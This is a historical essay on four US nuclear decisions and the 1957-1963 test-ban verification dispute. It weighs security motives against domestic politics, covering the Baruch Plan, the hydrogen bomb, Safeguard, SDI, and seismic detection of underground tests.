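*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a comparison of several countries, defends the security explanation by arguing that threats also shape domestic politics and norms. This is a fair point, since a politician can win votes with a bomb mainly because voters fear an enemy. The explanations overlap, so it helps to ask what officials would have done if they had faced the same enemy without worrying about an election or an agency's budget. Sagan wrote about countries acquiring their first nuclear weapons, but the same question applies to four decisions by the United States, which already had them.

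### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an international authority to take over uranium mines and every other dangerous stage of nuclear work. This would make cheating easier to spot, because any uranium mine run by a country would be a violation, whatever its purpose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

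Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 after making important changes to it. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, which left the Soviet Union to take the first risk. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and then discuss how to enforce the ban, which would have shifted that risk to the United States.

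Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). But Byrnes and President Truman had chosen him largely because senators trusted him, and the Senate would have to approve any treaty. A plan with automatic penalties was also easier to defend in Washington than one that depended on Soviet cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the administration had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946, which is about when Baruch made his speech. If so, American diplomats spent the rest of the year negotiating for a plan that their own government did not expect to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe also stress that the plan's supporters had very different motives, some sincere and others cynical.

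Secrecy made it harder to win support for the plan. In August 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing atomic information even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners, while the United States would have shared its knowledge with the international authority only in stages. Several scholars reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) think the plan failed partly because Soviet leaders saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. Their suspicion was reasonable, because even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have been the only country that knew from experience how to make them.

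But a more generous plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin reportedly told the heads of the Soviet programme to build a bomb as quickly as possible, because Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* adds that they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even want one. In December 1946 the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. American politics shaped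 the terms of the offer and gave Stalin an easier excuse to refuse it, but security concerns explain most of the failure.

### The advisory committee and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners, urged the others to answer with a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied the Pentagon for it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the campaign in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books.

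Strauss also had the question sent to the AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on the last weekend of October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort. Its members thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. The bomb's fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, was cheap, and a designer could keep adding more of it. Only the difficulty of delivering the bomb therefore limited the size of the explosion. A weapon that could devastate hundreds of square miles would be useful mainly for killing the population of cities. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and they asked in the same report for more atomic bombs for battlefield use.

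They disagreed about what to do if the Soviet Union went ahead. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, thought the United States should never build the Super. They argued that American restraint might set an example, and that if the Soviets did use such a weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test from a distance, so the pledge could work without inspectors.

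The six members' arguments fit together suspiciously well. They judged that the bomb was immoral, that it would damage America's reputation, that it might not work, that the Soviets might not build one within a decade, and that it would not matter much if they did. This looks like the avoidance of trade-offs that Jervis described.

The scientists' views had also changed. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, show that Fermi supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, urged it again from early 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. Oppenheimer and Conant had also endorsed the work before opposing it. Bundy, later a friend of Oppenheimer's, reluctantly suspected that disgust with the lobbying had hardened Oppenheimer's position. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that exploring the Super was unavoidable, and less than ten days later he opposed developing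 it at all. These changes don't prove motivated reasoning, because a scientist could reasonably support research into a remote possibility and then object when colleagues proposed to build the weapon as fast as possible.

### Truman's decision

On 31 January 1950, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), Truman publicly justified work on the bomb by citing his duty as commander-in-chief to defend the country "against any possible aggressor". The private record is mostly consistent with this. That day he met the three officials he had asked for advice: Secretary of State Acheson, AEC chairman Lilienthal and Defence Secretary Louis Johnson. He asked them, "Can the Russians do it?" They agreed that the Russians could, and Truman said the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

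Truman had already made up his mind after reading a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Truman also faced political pressure. McMahon hinted to the White House that Congress might react badly to a refusal, and Truman wanted to decide before newspaper articles started a public debate. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman complaining of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment". Soon afterwards, a reporter asked whether the country needed a soul-searching debate, and Truman told the reporter to read a statement by Acheson, according to a transcript published by The American Presidency Project.

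Secrecy made it hard to test the advisers' main strategic argument, that the existing atomic bombs were enough. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, did not know how many bombs the United States had or how powerful they were, so he could not say whether a Soviet hydrogen bomb would change the balance.

The security explanation does well on the most important point, which is whether American restraint would have led the Soviet Union to hold back. Bundy found no sign that Stalin hesitated to build a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists knew about the idea from their own work and from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos. They tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, so they must have started work well before the American test. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main Soviet designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint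 for either a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov had no reason to flatter the American advocates of the bomb, so his account is good evidence that restraint alone would not have set an example.

The United States did not necessarily have to hurry. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the Americans could have done nothing until the Soviet test of 1953 and still developed equivalent weapons in time, with a far larger stock of atomic bombs to protect them meanwhile. In a 1975 article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York also argued that the American test of 1952 probably helped the Soviets. It showed them that a better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to how that design worked. York thought that without the American test, the Soviets would probably not have tested a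 multi-megaton bomb until well after November 1955, when they did.

Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had appeared to break through first. The need for security justified research and a readiness to build the weapon, but fear of blame at home helps explain why Truman needed an answer in January, before officials had examined the alternatives.

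The most promising alternative was an agreement not to test hydrogen bombs, an idea Bundy developed from Fermi and Rabi's proposal. Neither side could be confident in such a weapon without testing it, and American instruments had already detected the Soviet atomic test. Theoretical research could have continued while diplomats found out whether Stalin was interested. But nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further, no official studied it, and no one presented it to Truman. Stalin might well have refused, as Bundy concedes, but the United States would have lost little by asking.

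### The first test and the 1952 election

The AEC scheduled the first test of a hydrogen device, codenamed Mike, for 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election. Two groups wanted to postpone it, for different reasons. One was a State Department panel on disarmament. *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, among those at its 6 May meeting. That month the panel's members agreed to propose a delay. Bush argued that the test would end the last chance to prevent hydrogen bombs by agreement, and he took this argument as far as Secretary of State Acheson. Acheson thought the project had too much technical success and political support to be stopped, and nobody put Bush's argument to Truman.

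Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, wanted a much shorter delay. Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, reproduces parts of Bethe's letter that September to Gordon Dean, the AEC's new chairman. Bethe expected news of the test to leak and feared that politicians would use it in the campaign. He worried that voters might then believe the country was invincible and could risk a major war, and that officials could not correct them properly because the best arguments were secret. He also thought Western Europeans might be more frightened than reassured. Bethe preferred 15 November, and wrote that a delay of two weeks or a month would have an "almost unnoticeable" effect on the programme.

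The technical facts support Bethe. The device weighed about 80 tons and was too large to be a weapon. Officials expected to need about 18 months after a successful test to put hydrogen bombs into the stockpile, so a two-week delay could hardly have mattered. The test went ahead on schedule. According to Bundy, Truman regarded the suggestion to wait until after the election as an attempt to let politics affect national security. Truman was not running for re-election, and nothing in these documents suggests that the date was meant to help the Democrats. But testing three days before an election could affect politics just as much as waiting, even if keeping to the schedule felt neutral. Newspapers did not report the test until 7 November, after the election.

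Officials also thought about prestige. *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments*, a National Security Council memorandum dated 21 October 1952, shows that the State Department, the Pentagon and the AEC reviewed a plan for the test's effect on opinion. This is weak evidence about motive, since any government would have needed to prepare for the news. The norms explanation is more useful for understanding the scientists' side of the argument, because both groups of advisers warned in 1949 that the weapon would hurt America's moral standing.

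### Sentinel and Safeguard

By the mid-1960s the US Army had spent years asking to deploy a system to shoot down incoming missiles, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, kept refusing. Spinardi (2010) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* that McNamara refused because he thought that the technology would soon be out of date, that money spent on other measures would save more American lives, and that a defence would feed the arms race. If an extra warhead costs the attacker less than it costs the defender to stop it, the attacker can always restore the threat, leaving both countries poorer and no safer.

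McNamara made this argument in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, then announced that the United States would build a missile defence after all. The stated reason was that China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb that June, might later have a few simple missiles. He said there were "marginal grounds" for a light defence against them. The system, called Sentinel, could also protect some American missiles and intercept a missile launched by accident.

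In Spinardi's account, President Johnson worried instead that Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap" in anti-ballistic missiles. He had led a Senate hearing on the supposed missile gap in 1960 and knew how well such accusations could work. He pushed McNamara toward a compromise, and defending against China gave them a reason to build a system that would not try to stop a full Soviet attack. The speech was closer to a concession than a lie, because McNamara stated his objections openly and claimed very little for the system, though he did not mention the election.

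Johnson's political problem explains the timing of the Sentinel decision better than security does. McNamara had turned down the Army's requests for missile defences for years, and the Chinese missiles that Sentinel was supposed to stop did not yet exist. The security explanation still has some merit, because China had nuclear weapons and in June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected McNamara's argument that both countries should limit defences.

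Sentinel soon became unpopular because ten of its fifteen sites were to be in or near major cities, an objection its planners had not expected. Critics called these sites "megaton magnets" because they would attract Soviet warheads. Richard Nixon's new administration halted the programme in February 1969. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, said the halt was meant "to pull the teeth of public criticism". In March Nixon announced a very similar system called Safeguard, whose first sites would protect American ICBMs in Montana and North Dakota.

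Officials disagreed about what Safeguard was for. Kissinger told Nixon that some supporters wanted it to protect missiles and thought that defending cities against the Soviets would provoke an arms race. Others saw it as the first step toward defending cities. Safeguard could still attract votes from both groups, even though their aims were incompatible.

The White House treated the fight in Congress over the ABM partly as a campaign against Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading opponent. Patrick Buchanan, a Nixon adviser, suggested releasing secret information about Soviet and Chinese forces when it would most damage Kennedy. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, objected that this would be as insidious as anything the opponents were doing. The White House also looked for friendly experts. In April 1969 Kissinger sent a colleague a memorandum titled "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased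 Views on the ABM", which named scientists "who probably favor the ABM". In August the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew's casting vote saved the programme.

Supporters later argued that Safeguard had been worth having as something to trade, and some evidence supports this. Soviet negotiators said in 1969 that Safeguard worried them, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites. Kosygin had rejected such limits in 1967, before the United States had a system to give up. The National Security Archive reports that Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale" for the sites that protected ICBMs.

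Kissinger had not always seen the system as something to trade away, though. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a complete ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more destructive and might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. In 1970 American negotiators offered to limit each side to defending its capital. The National Security Archive suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected a refusal, which would have helped them get money for more sites, but the Soviets were interested. They had already scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they realised that a determined attack would get through. Safeguard may have helped produce the treaty, but the Soviets had their own reasons for wanting one, and the bargaining argument makes the policy look more deliberate than it was.

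The Army declared Safeguard's only completed site operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down, and the site went out of service the following February. The system had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 prices. Because its approval had depended on politics, Safeguard had few defenders once the politics changed. Spinardi takes the shutdown as evidence against the idea that military and industrial interests can keep any large weapons programme alive.

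### The Strategic Defense Initiative and Reykjavik

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. It studied lasers, particle beams and interceptor missiles, some of them in orbit, that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Reagan's stated reason was that protecting people was morally better than threatening to avenge them.

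Some people around Reagan had other purposes for SDI. Robert McFarlane, then the deputy national security adviser, hoped the Soviets would give up many of their missiles to stop it. SDI also gave the administration an answer to the popular movement for a nuclear freeze, at a time when Congress was resisting a new American missile. But Reagan seems to have meant what he said. He had for years disliked relying on retaliation, and he made much the same argument to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private as he had on television.

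The technical objections to SDI were serious. Even a defence that stopped 95 per cent of 8,000 warheads would let 400 through, enough to destroy every large American city. Weapons in orbit would be targets, and nobody could test the whole system against a realistic attack before having to rely on it. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society reported that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether lasers and particle beams could stop missiles. Paul Nitze, the former Team B member who was now advising Reagan on arms control, said in 1985 that any defence must survive an attack and cost less to expand than the Soviets would spend to overcome it. This was close to McNamara's old argument. The administration accepted Nitze's conditions, but SDI never met them.

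The 1972 treaty was another obstacle because it banned developing space-based missile defences. The National Security Archive recounts how government lawyers strained to find a reading that allowed what SDI needed. Reagan said at a press conference that officials had realised the "narrow interpretation" could interfere with the programme. Officials started with the conclusion they needed and then looked for a rule to support it, much as Kunda's experiments would predict. Americans who had negotiated the treaty disputed the new reading, and the Clinton administration later abandoned it.

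Reagan's belief in SDI faced its hardest test at Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986, when he and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and then all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement. When Reagan promised to share the finished defence, Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. Reagan also compared SDI to the gas masks that countries kept after banning poison gas. This comparison supported keeping a defence in case of cheating, but it did not explain why the research needed to leave the laboratory so soon. SDI was so far from a working system that the limit might have delayed it very little, although Reagan's advisers disagreed about this.

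Admirers of SDI say that it frightened the Soviets into negotiating. The claim has some merit, since limiting weapons in space was a major Soviet aim when arms talks resumed in 1985. But SDI could win concessions at Reykjavik only if Reagan would accept limits on it, and he would not. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition of a treaty on medium-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed one that December. Sakharov had been arguing that the Soviet Union could overcome a space defence cheaply and should not let it block arms reductions. Soviet leaders had probably taken SDI too seriously as well.

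It is also unclear whether Reagan's refusal prevented an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons. Reagan had not consulted the Joint Chiefs or the European allies about giving up ballistic missiles, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was horrified when she heard. The Senate would have had to approve any treaty.

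## The dispute over whether a nuclear test ban could be verified, 1957 to 1963

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. The talks stalled over whether anyone could catch a country secretly testing bombs underground. Seismologists could estimate how many suspicious tremors would go unexplained each year even with a monitoring network. How many a treaty should tolerate was a separate question, because it depended on how much a few small secret tests would help the cheater and how dangerous it was to have no treaty. Officials often argued as though better measurements would settle the matter.

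When scientists from both sides first met in Geneva in July 1958, they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion.

### Detecting a tremor and identifying a bomb

A nuclear bomb that explodes in the open air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. If it explodes deep enough underground, distant stations can detect only seismic waves, the vibrations that travel through the ground. The fastest are P-waves, which squeeze and stretch rock much as sound waves do air. Seismologists can locate the source of P-waves from their arrival times at several stations.

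Earthquakes make P-waves too. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the dispute, estimates that about ten earthquakes a day worldwide are as strong as a small underground test. Detecting a seismic event is much easier than identifying it, which means telling whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

The experts of 1958 relied on "first motion", the direction in which the ground first moves, to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every station should move up first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should move down first. A clear downward first motion at any station therefore rules out a bomb. When the tremor is small, however, background noise hides the first motion. The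 tremor is probably an earthquake, but nobody can be sure without sending inspectors.

### The Rainier test

On 19 September 1957 the Livermore laboratory exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb, codenamed Rainier, in a tunnel under a Nevada mesa. Harold Stassen, who had just resigned as Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, told a Senate subcommittee on 28 February 1958 that every seismic instrument within 1,000 miles had recorded it. He thought 11 or 12 monitoring stations in the Soviet Union would be enough to police a ban. On 6 March the Atomic Energy Commission issued a report that gave about 250 miles as "the maximum distance at which the shot was recorded" (quoted in the Pahrump Valley Times).

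I. F. Stone, a journalist who published his own weekly newsletter, had kept a *New York Times* story that briefly reported detections of the test in Toronto, Rome and Tokyo. According to the Reno News & Review, Stone asked the AEC to explain, then drove to the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a government office with a seismology laboratory. The staff doubted the reports from overseas but gave Stone a list of 19 other stations that had detected Rainier. In a correction on 10 March, the AEC said that a station in Alaska, 2,320 miles away, had recorded the test.

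Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, told Congress that the error was "entirely inadvertent". But the Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958), a newsletter published that month, reports that the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy recalled AEC officials mentioning the Alaskan recording in closed hearings in January. Some people at the AEC therefore knew the truth two months before the false report. The mistake also suited an agency that wanted to keep testing, and it came within a week of Stassen's testimony.

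Stone thought the AEC had lied. The evidence shows that it published a convenient number without checking it properly, but not that anyone made the number up. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event* says that officials announced the test in advance so that stations across the United States and Canada could try to record it, which makes a planned cover-up less likely. The AEC also corrected itself within four days, and whoever wrote the report may not have known what colleagues had told Congress.

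The Alaskan recording was weaker evidence than either side realised. Richards and Zavales note that the station's trace for that day shows many other signals about as large as Rainier's. Seismologists could pick out the right one because they knew when the bomb had gone off. Libby had made a similar point in March 1958, writing that it was not yet clear whether distant stations could identify a test without being alerted first. The recording disproved the AEC's 250-mile figure, but it was poor evidence that a distant station could catch a secret test. It was also a poor measure of the limits of detection, because one station's faint signal is little guide to what several good stations could detect together.

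### The Bethe panel and the Geneva system

Early in 1958 James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under Hans Bethe to study whether a test ban could be monitored. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) circulated the panel's secret appendices. The appendices estimated that about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China could detect nearly all underground explosions of 1 kiloton or more, but could not identify them as nuclear. About 2,100 earthquakes a year in those countries would resemble explosions of 1 to 5 kilotons. Seismologists could recognise about 85 per cent of these as earthquakes, leaving about 300 for inspectors. If the treaty covered only tests of 5 kilotons or more, about 35 would be left.

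These figures rested on a doubtful rule taken from quarry blasts, that ground motion grows as the 1.2 power of the bomb's yield. Under this rule, tripling the yield makes the signal 3.7 times stronger, whereas later measurements in Nevada implied about 2.4 times. The panel's rule favoured a ban, because it implied that larger tests would stand out more from earthquakes. But Bethe and his co-author, Harold Brown of Livermore, acknowledged that the rule had to fail at some point, since it implied that a bomb of about 100 kilotons would turn all of its energy into seismic waves.

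Edward Teller complained that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion, but Brown and Bethe had written an appendix on concealment. It included the possibility that a large cavity might make a test look ten times smaller. The appendix was secret, so most people who heard Teller's complaint could not check it.

Khrushchev at first refused Eisenhower's proposal for a meeting of technical experts, saying that a test ban was a political question. Eisenhower replied that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that the two countries had already decided on a ban, while the Americans thought the scientists would find out whether one was feasible. The American delegation consisted of scientists, with three junior diplomats as observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

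In Geneva the Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts and argued that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, which became known as the Geneva system. Its designers expected it to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 a year unexplained. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year once treaty negotiations opened on 31 October.

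### New data and four policies

Before that deadline, the United States ran a last test series, Hardtack II. Only two of its eight underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, were useful for judging the Geneva system. The seismic signal was about 60 per cent as strong as expected, and the first motion was harder to read. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a group of seismologists concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about 5-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones.

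James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told a meeting of senior officials that the ability to detect tests had hardly changed and that the difficulty was identification. In a letter circulated for the same meeting, the AEC wrote that the system's "detection capability" was probably "much less" than scientists had thought, and recommended banning only tests in the atmosphere. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, also expressed concern that long negotiations would delay American testing. The AEC's principle of banning only what inspectors could police was defensible, but it also let the agency keep most of its programme.

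Killian's committee suggested other solutions, such as adding instruments, inspecting only a random share of the unexplained tremors, or allowing very small tests. It warned that estimating how well inspections would deter cheating required "a complex judgment which cannot be made on technical grounds alone".

In January 1959 a new panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner proposed ways to improve the Geneva system. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959) records its advice: use 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, and add unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones. Smith, in *Note From Smith to Gray*, a White House summary, shows what four agencies made of the report:

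| Agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| State Department | Publish the findings, share them with the Soviets and study detection with joint explosions |
| Defense Department | Ban only underground tests above about 20 kilotons until a better system is working |
| AEC | Ban only atmospheric tests and carry out more underground ones to study detection |
| US Information Agency | Keep the report from the public for now and ban only tests above ground |

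This is close to the comparison that Kunda recommended, in which people with different wishes receive the same evidence. All four agencies had the same seismological evidence, and none had to misstate it to reach the policy it preferred. Some of their caution was sensible. The defence secretary, Neil McElroy, pointed out that the promised improvements rested largely on theory, as the first estimates for the Geneva system had. But each agency also had to make a political judgement to get from that uncertainty to its policy.

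### The numbers of 1959

Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the Air Force, testified to Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. These figures did the most to discourage supporters of a ban. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number of such earthquakes was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several separate assumptions. The table below gives magnitudes on a logarithmic scale, where each extra unit means ten times as much ground motion.

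| Question | Romney in 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more | about 20,000 | about 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a Geneva-type network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |

The number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for bombs depended heavily on the assumed relation between a bomb's yield and its seismic magnitude. Romney apparently used the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y, where m is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. This gives a 5-kiloton bomb a magnitude of about 4.4. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the relation turned out to be m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, which gives the same bomb a magnitude of almost 5.0 and means it would shake the ground about four times as hard as Romney's formula implied.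 American officials reported in 1962 that about 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year exceeded magnitude 4.0, but only 40 exceeded 4.75. On those figures, correcting the formula would by itself reduce the number of earthquakes that looked like bombs by about two-thirds.

American experts had reason to be careful about applying Nevada's formula elsewhere. Another State Department paper warned that all deep underground nuclear tests had taken place in one kind of Nevada rock and that extrapolating to others "could be very misleading". In March 1960 the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada, which was about right. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, said he did not accept the claim because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. It was fair to ask for details, but nobody had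 demanded comparable proof that Soviet rock behaved like Nevada's. The Americans first saw clearly how much the type of rock mattered in December 1961, when a 3-kiloton test in New Mexico salt gave stronger signals than the 5-kiloton Hardtack test.

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts mistakenly took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted the threshold in March, although they also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and offered no quota of inspections. The mistake would have favoured the United States, because at the sites the two countries later used, the limit would have allowed American tests of up to about 10 kilotons but Soviet tests of only up to 2.5.

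Seismologists also learned a better way to identify explosions. Besides P-waves, earthquakes produce slower waves that spread along the earth's surface. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared earthquakes and explosions with P-waves of the same size, and found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than any of the explosions did. A later study by Lynn Sykes and colleagues found that 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more had to be earthquakes because they were deeper than 30 kilometres or more than 25 kilometres out at sea. Surface waves identified all the rest. Berkner's panel had suggested using surface waves in January 1959, but the negotiators kept relying on first motion, which proved very unreliable.

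Romney was judging a network that other people had designed, using the method they had chosen, so he can't be blamed for not counting on a technique that nobody had yet established. The earthquake count is harder to excuse, because officials had extrapolated the Soviet figures from records made in 1932 and 1936. All three errors in the table also made a ban look harder to police, which suited the Defense Department. If the errors were independent and equally likely to fall either way, this would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence of bias. Romney also signed the panel's report on how to improve the system, and by March 1963 he was telling Congress that a network could detect most tests in granite down to 1 kiloton. His mistakes seem to have come more from thin data and habitual caution. The signs of motivated reasoning are stronger at the AEC, in its handling of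 Rainier and in its letter about Hardtack.

### The "big hole"

Early in 1959 Latter proposed that a country could cheat on a test ban by setting off bombs in large underground cavities. An ordinary buried explosion crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays too low to crush or permanently deform them, so the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton one.

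Berkner (1959), in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, reported his panel's conclusion that a cavity could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". This wording left room for a larger effect, though people often quote the figure as a flat tenfold. The panel's theoretical calculation gave a factor of about 700 at distant stations. The members did not trust that number because they were "entirely ignorant" about how often rock has cracks that would spoil the effect. The theory also predicted a shock about 30 times weaker than the one scientists had measured from explosions in the air, and nobody could explain the discrepancy. However, two Hardtack tests of about the same yield had produced signals that differed tenfold without anyone trying to muffle them.

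The panel did not thoroughly examine how a cheater would dig the cavity needed to muffle a test. It estimated that a 1-kiloton test would need a cavity 33 metres in radius, or 150,000 cubic metres, and the volume grows in proportion to the yield. A cheater could perhaps wash out a cavity for 7 kilotons from a salt deposit in six months to a year, for 4 to 7 million dollars. Hiding 300 kilotons would take a cavity of 45 million cubic metres, more than 400 metres across, and the digging would also have to stay secret. Muffling was therefore a serious problem for a ban on small tests, but much less of one for a ban on large tests.

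Latter and Bethe presented the theory to the Soviets in Geneva in late 1959. Bethe thought they seemed stunned, since the theory implied that Americans expected them to cheat on a massive scale. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. But negotiators have to consider evasion, and Bethe was a leading supporter of a ban, so the theory was more than a pretext for blocking one. The Soviet scientists eventually agreed that the theory was valid, but pointed out that nobody had shown it would work in practice. In 1960 American experiments with chemical explosives supported the theory but gave a factor below 300. The United States then planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons, costing $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started digging.

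### Inspections and Soviet secrecy

The Soviet government resisted inspection throughout the talks. Many Americans suspected that it meant to cheat, while Soviet officials said that inspectors would be spies. The CIA's contribution to the Bethe report partly supports the Soviet complaint. In it, Herbert Scoville wrote that monitoring stations and inspection teams would "greatly increase our overt and covert intelligence collection capabilities", which he called a bonus. Khrushchev was also bluffing about his missiles, so he had reason to keep foreigners out even if he never planned a secret test.

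The Soviets, like the Americans, often made technical arguments that suited their political position. They refused to consider the Hardtack data because the instruments differed from those specified in Geneva. The Americans replied that the instruments they used had performed better. A stronger objection was that fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two main tests were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Soviets also complained that the Americans had averaged in readings from the "shadow zone", between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where seismic waves are faint, which lowered the calculated magnitudes. From 1962 the Soviets insisted that each country could monitor a ban from outside with its own instruments. This later proved largely true for all but small tests, but the Soviets had not shown it at the time.

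On 28 August 1961 the United States offered to drop the 4.75 threshold in return for more monitoring posts or inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union ended its moratorium, then began a huge series of tests that it had plainly been preparing for some time. American distrust was therefore reasonable. But Scoville had predicted in 1958 that the Soviets were more likely to abandon a moratorium on a false pretext than to test in secret, and inspections could not have stopped them from abandoning it.

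As their data improved, the Americans reduced the number of inspections they wanted in the Soviet Union from 20 a year to between 8 and 10. Khrushchev would accept two or three. The Americans now expected about 10 to 15 unidentified events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more there. If there were 12 such earthquakes and one secret test, and inspectors chose among the 13 at random, three inspections would reach the test 23 per cent of the time and eight would reach it 62 per cent. With three secret tests instead of one, the chance of reaching at least one would be 52 per cent with three inspections and 92 per cent with eight.

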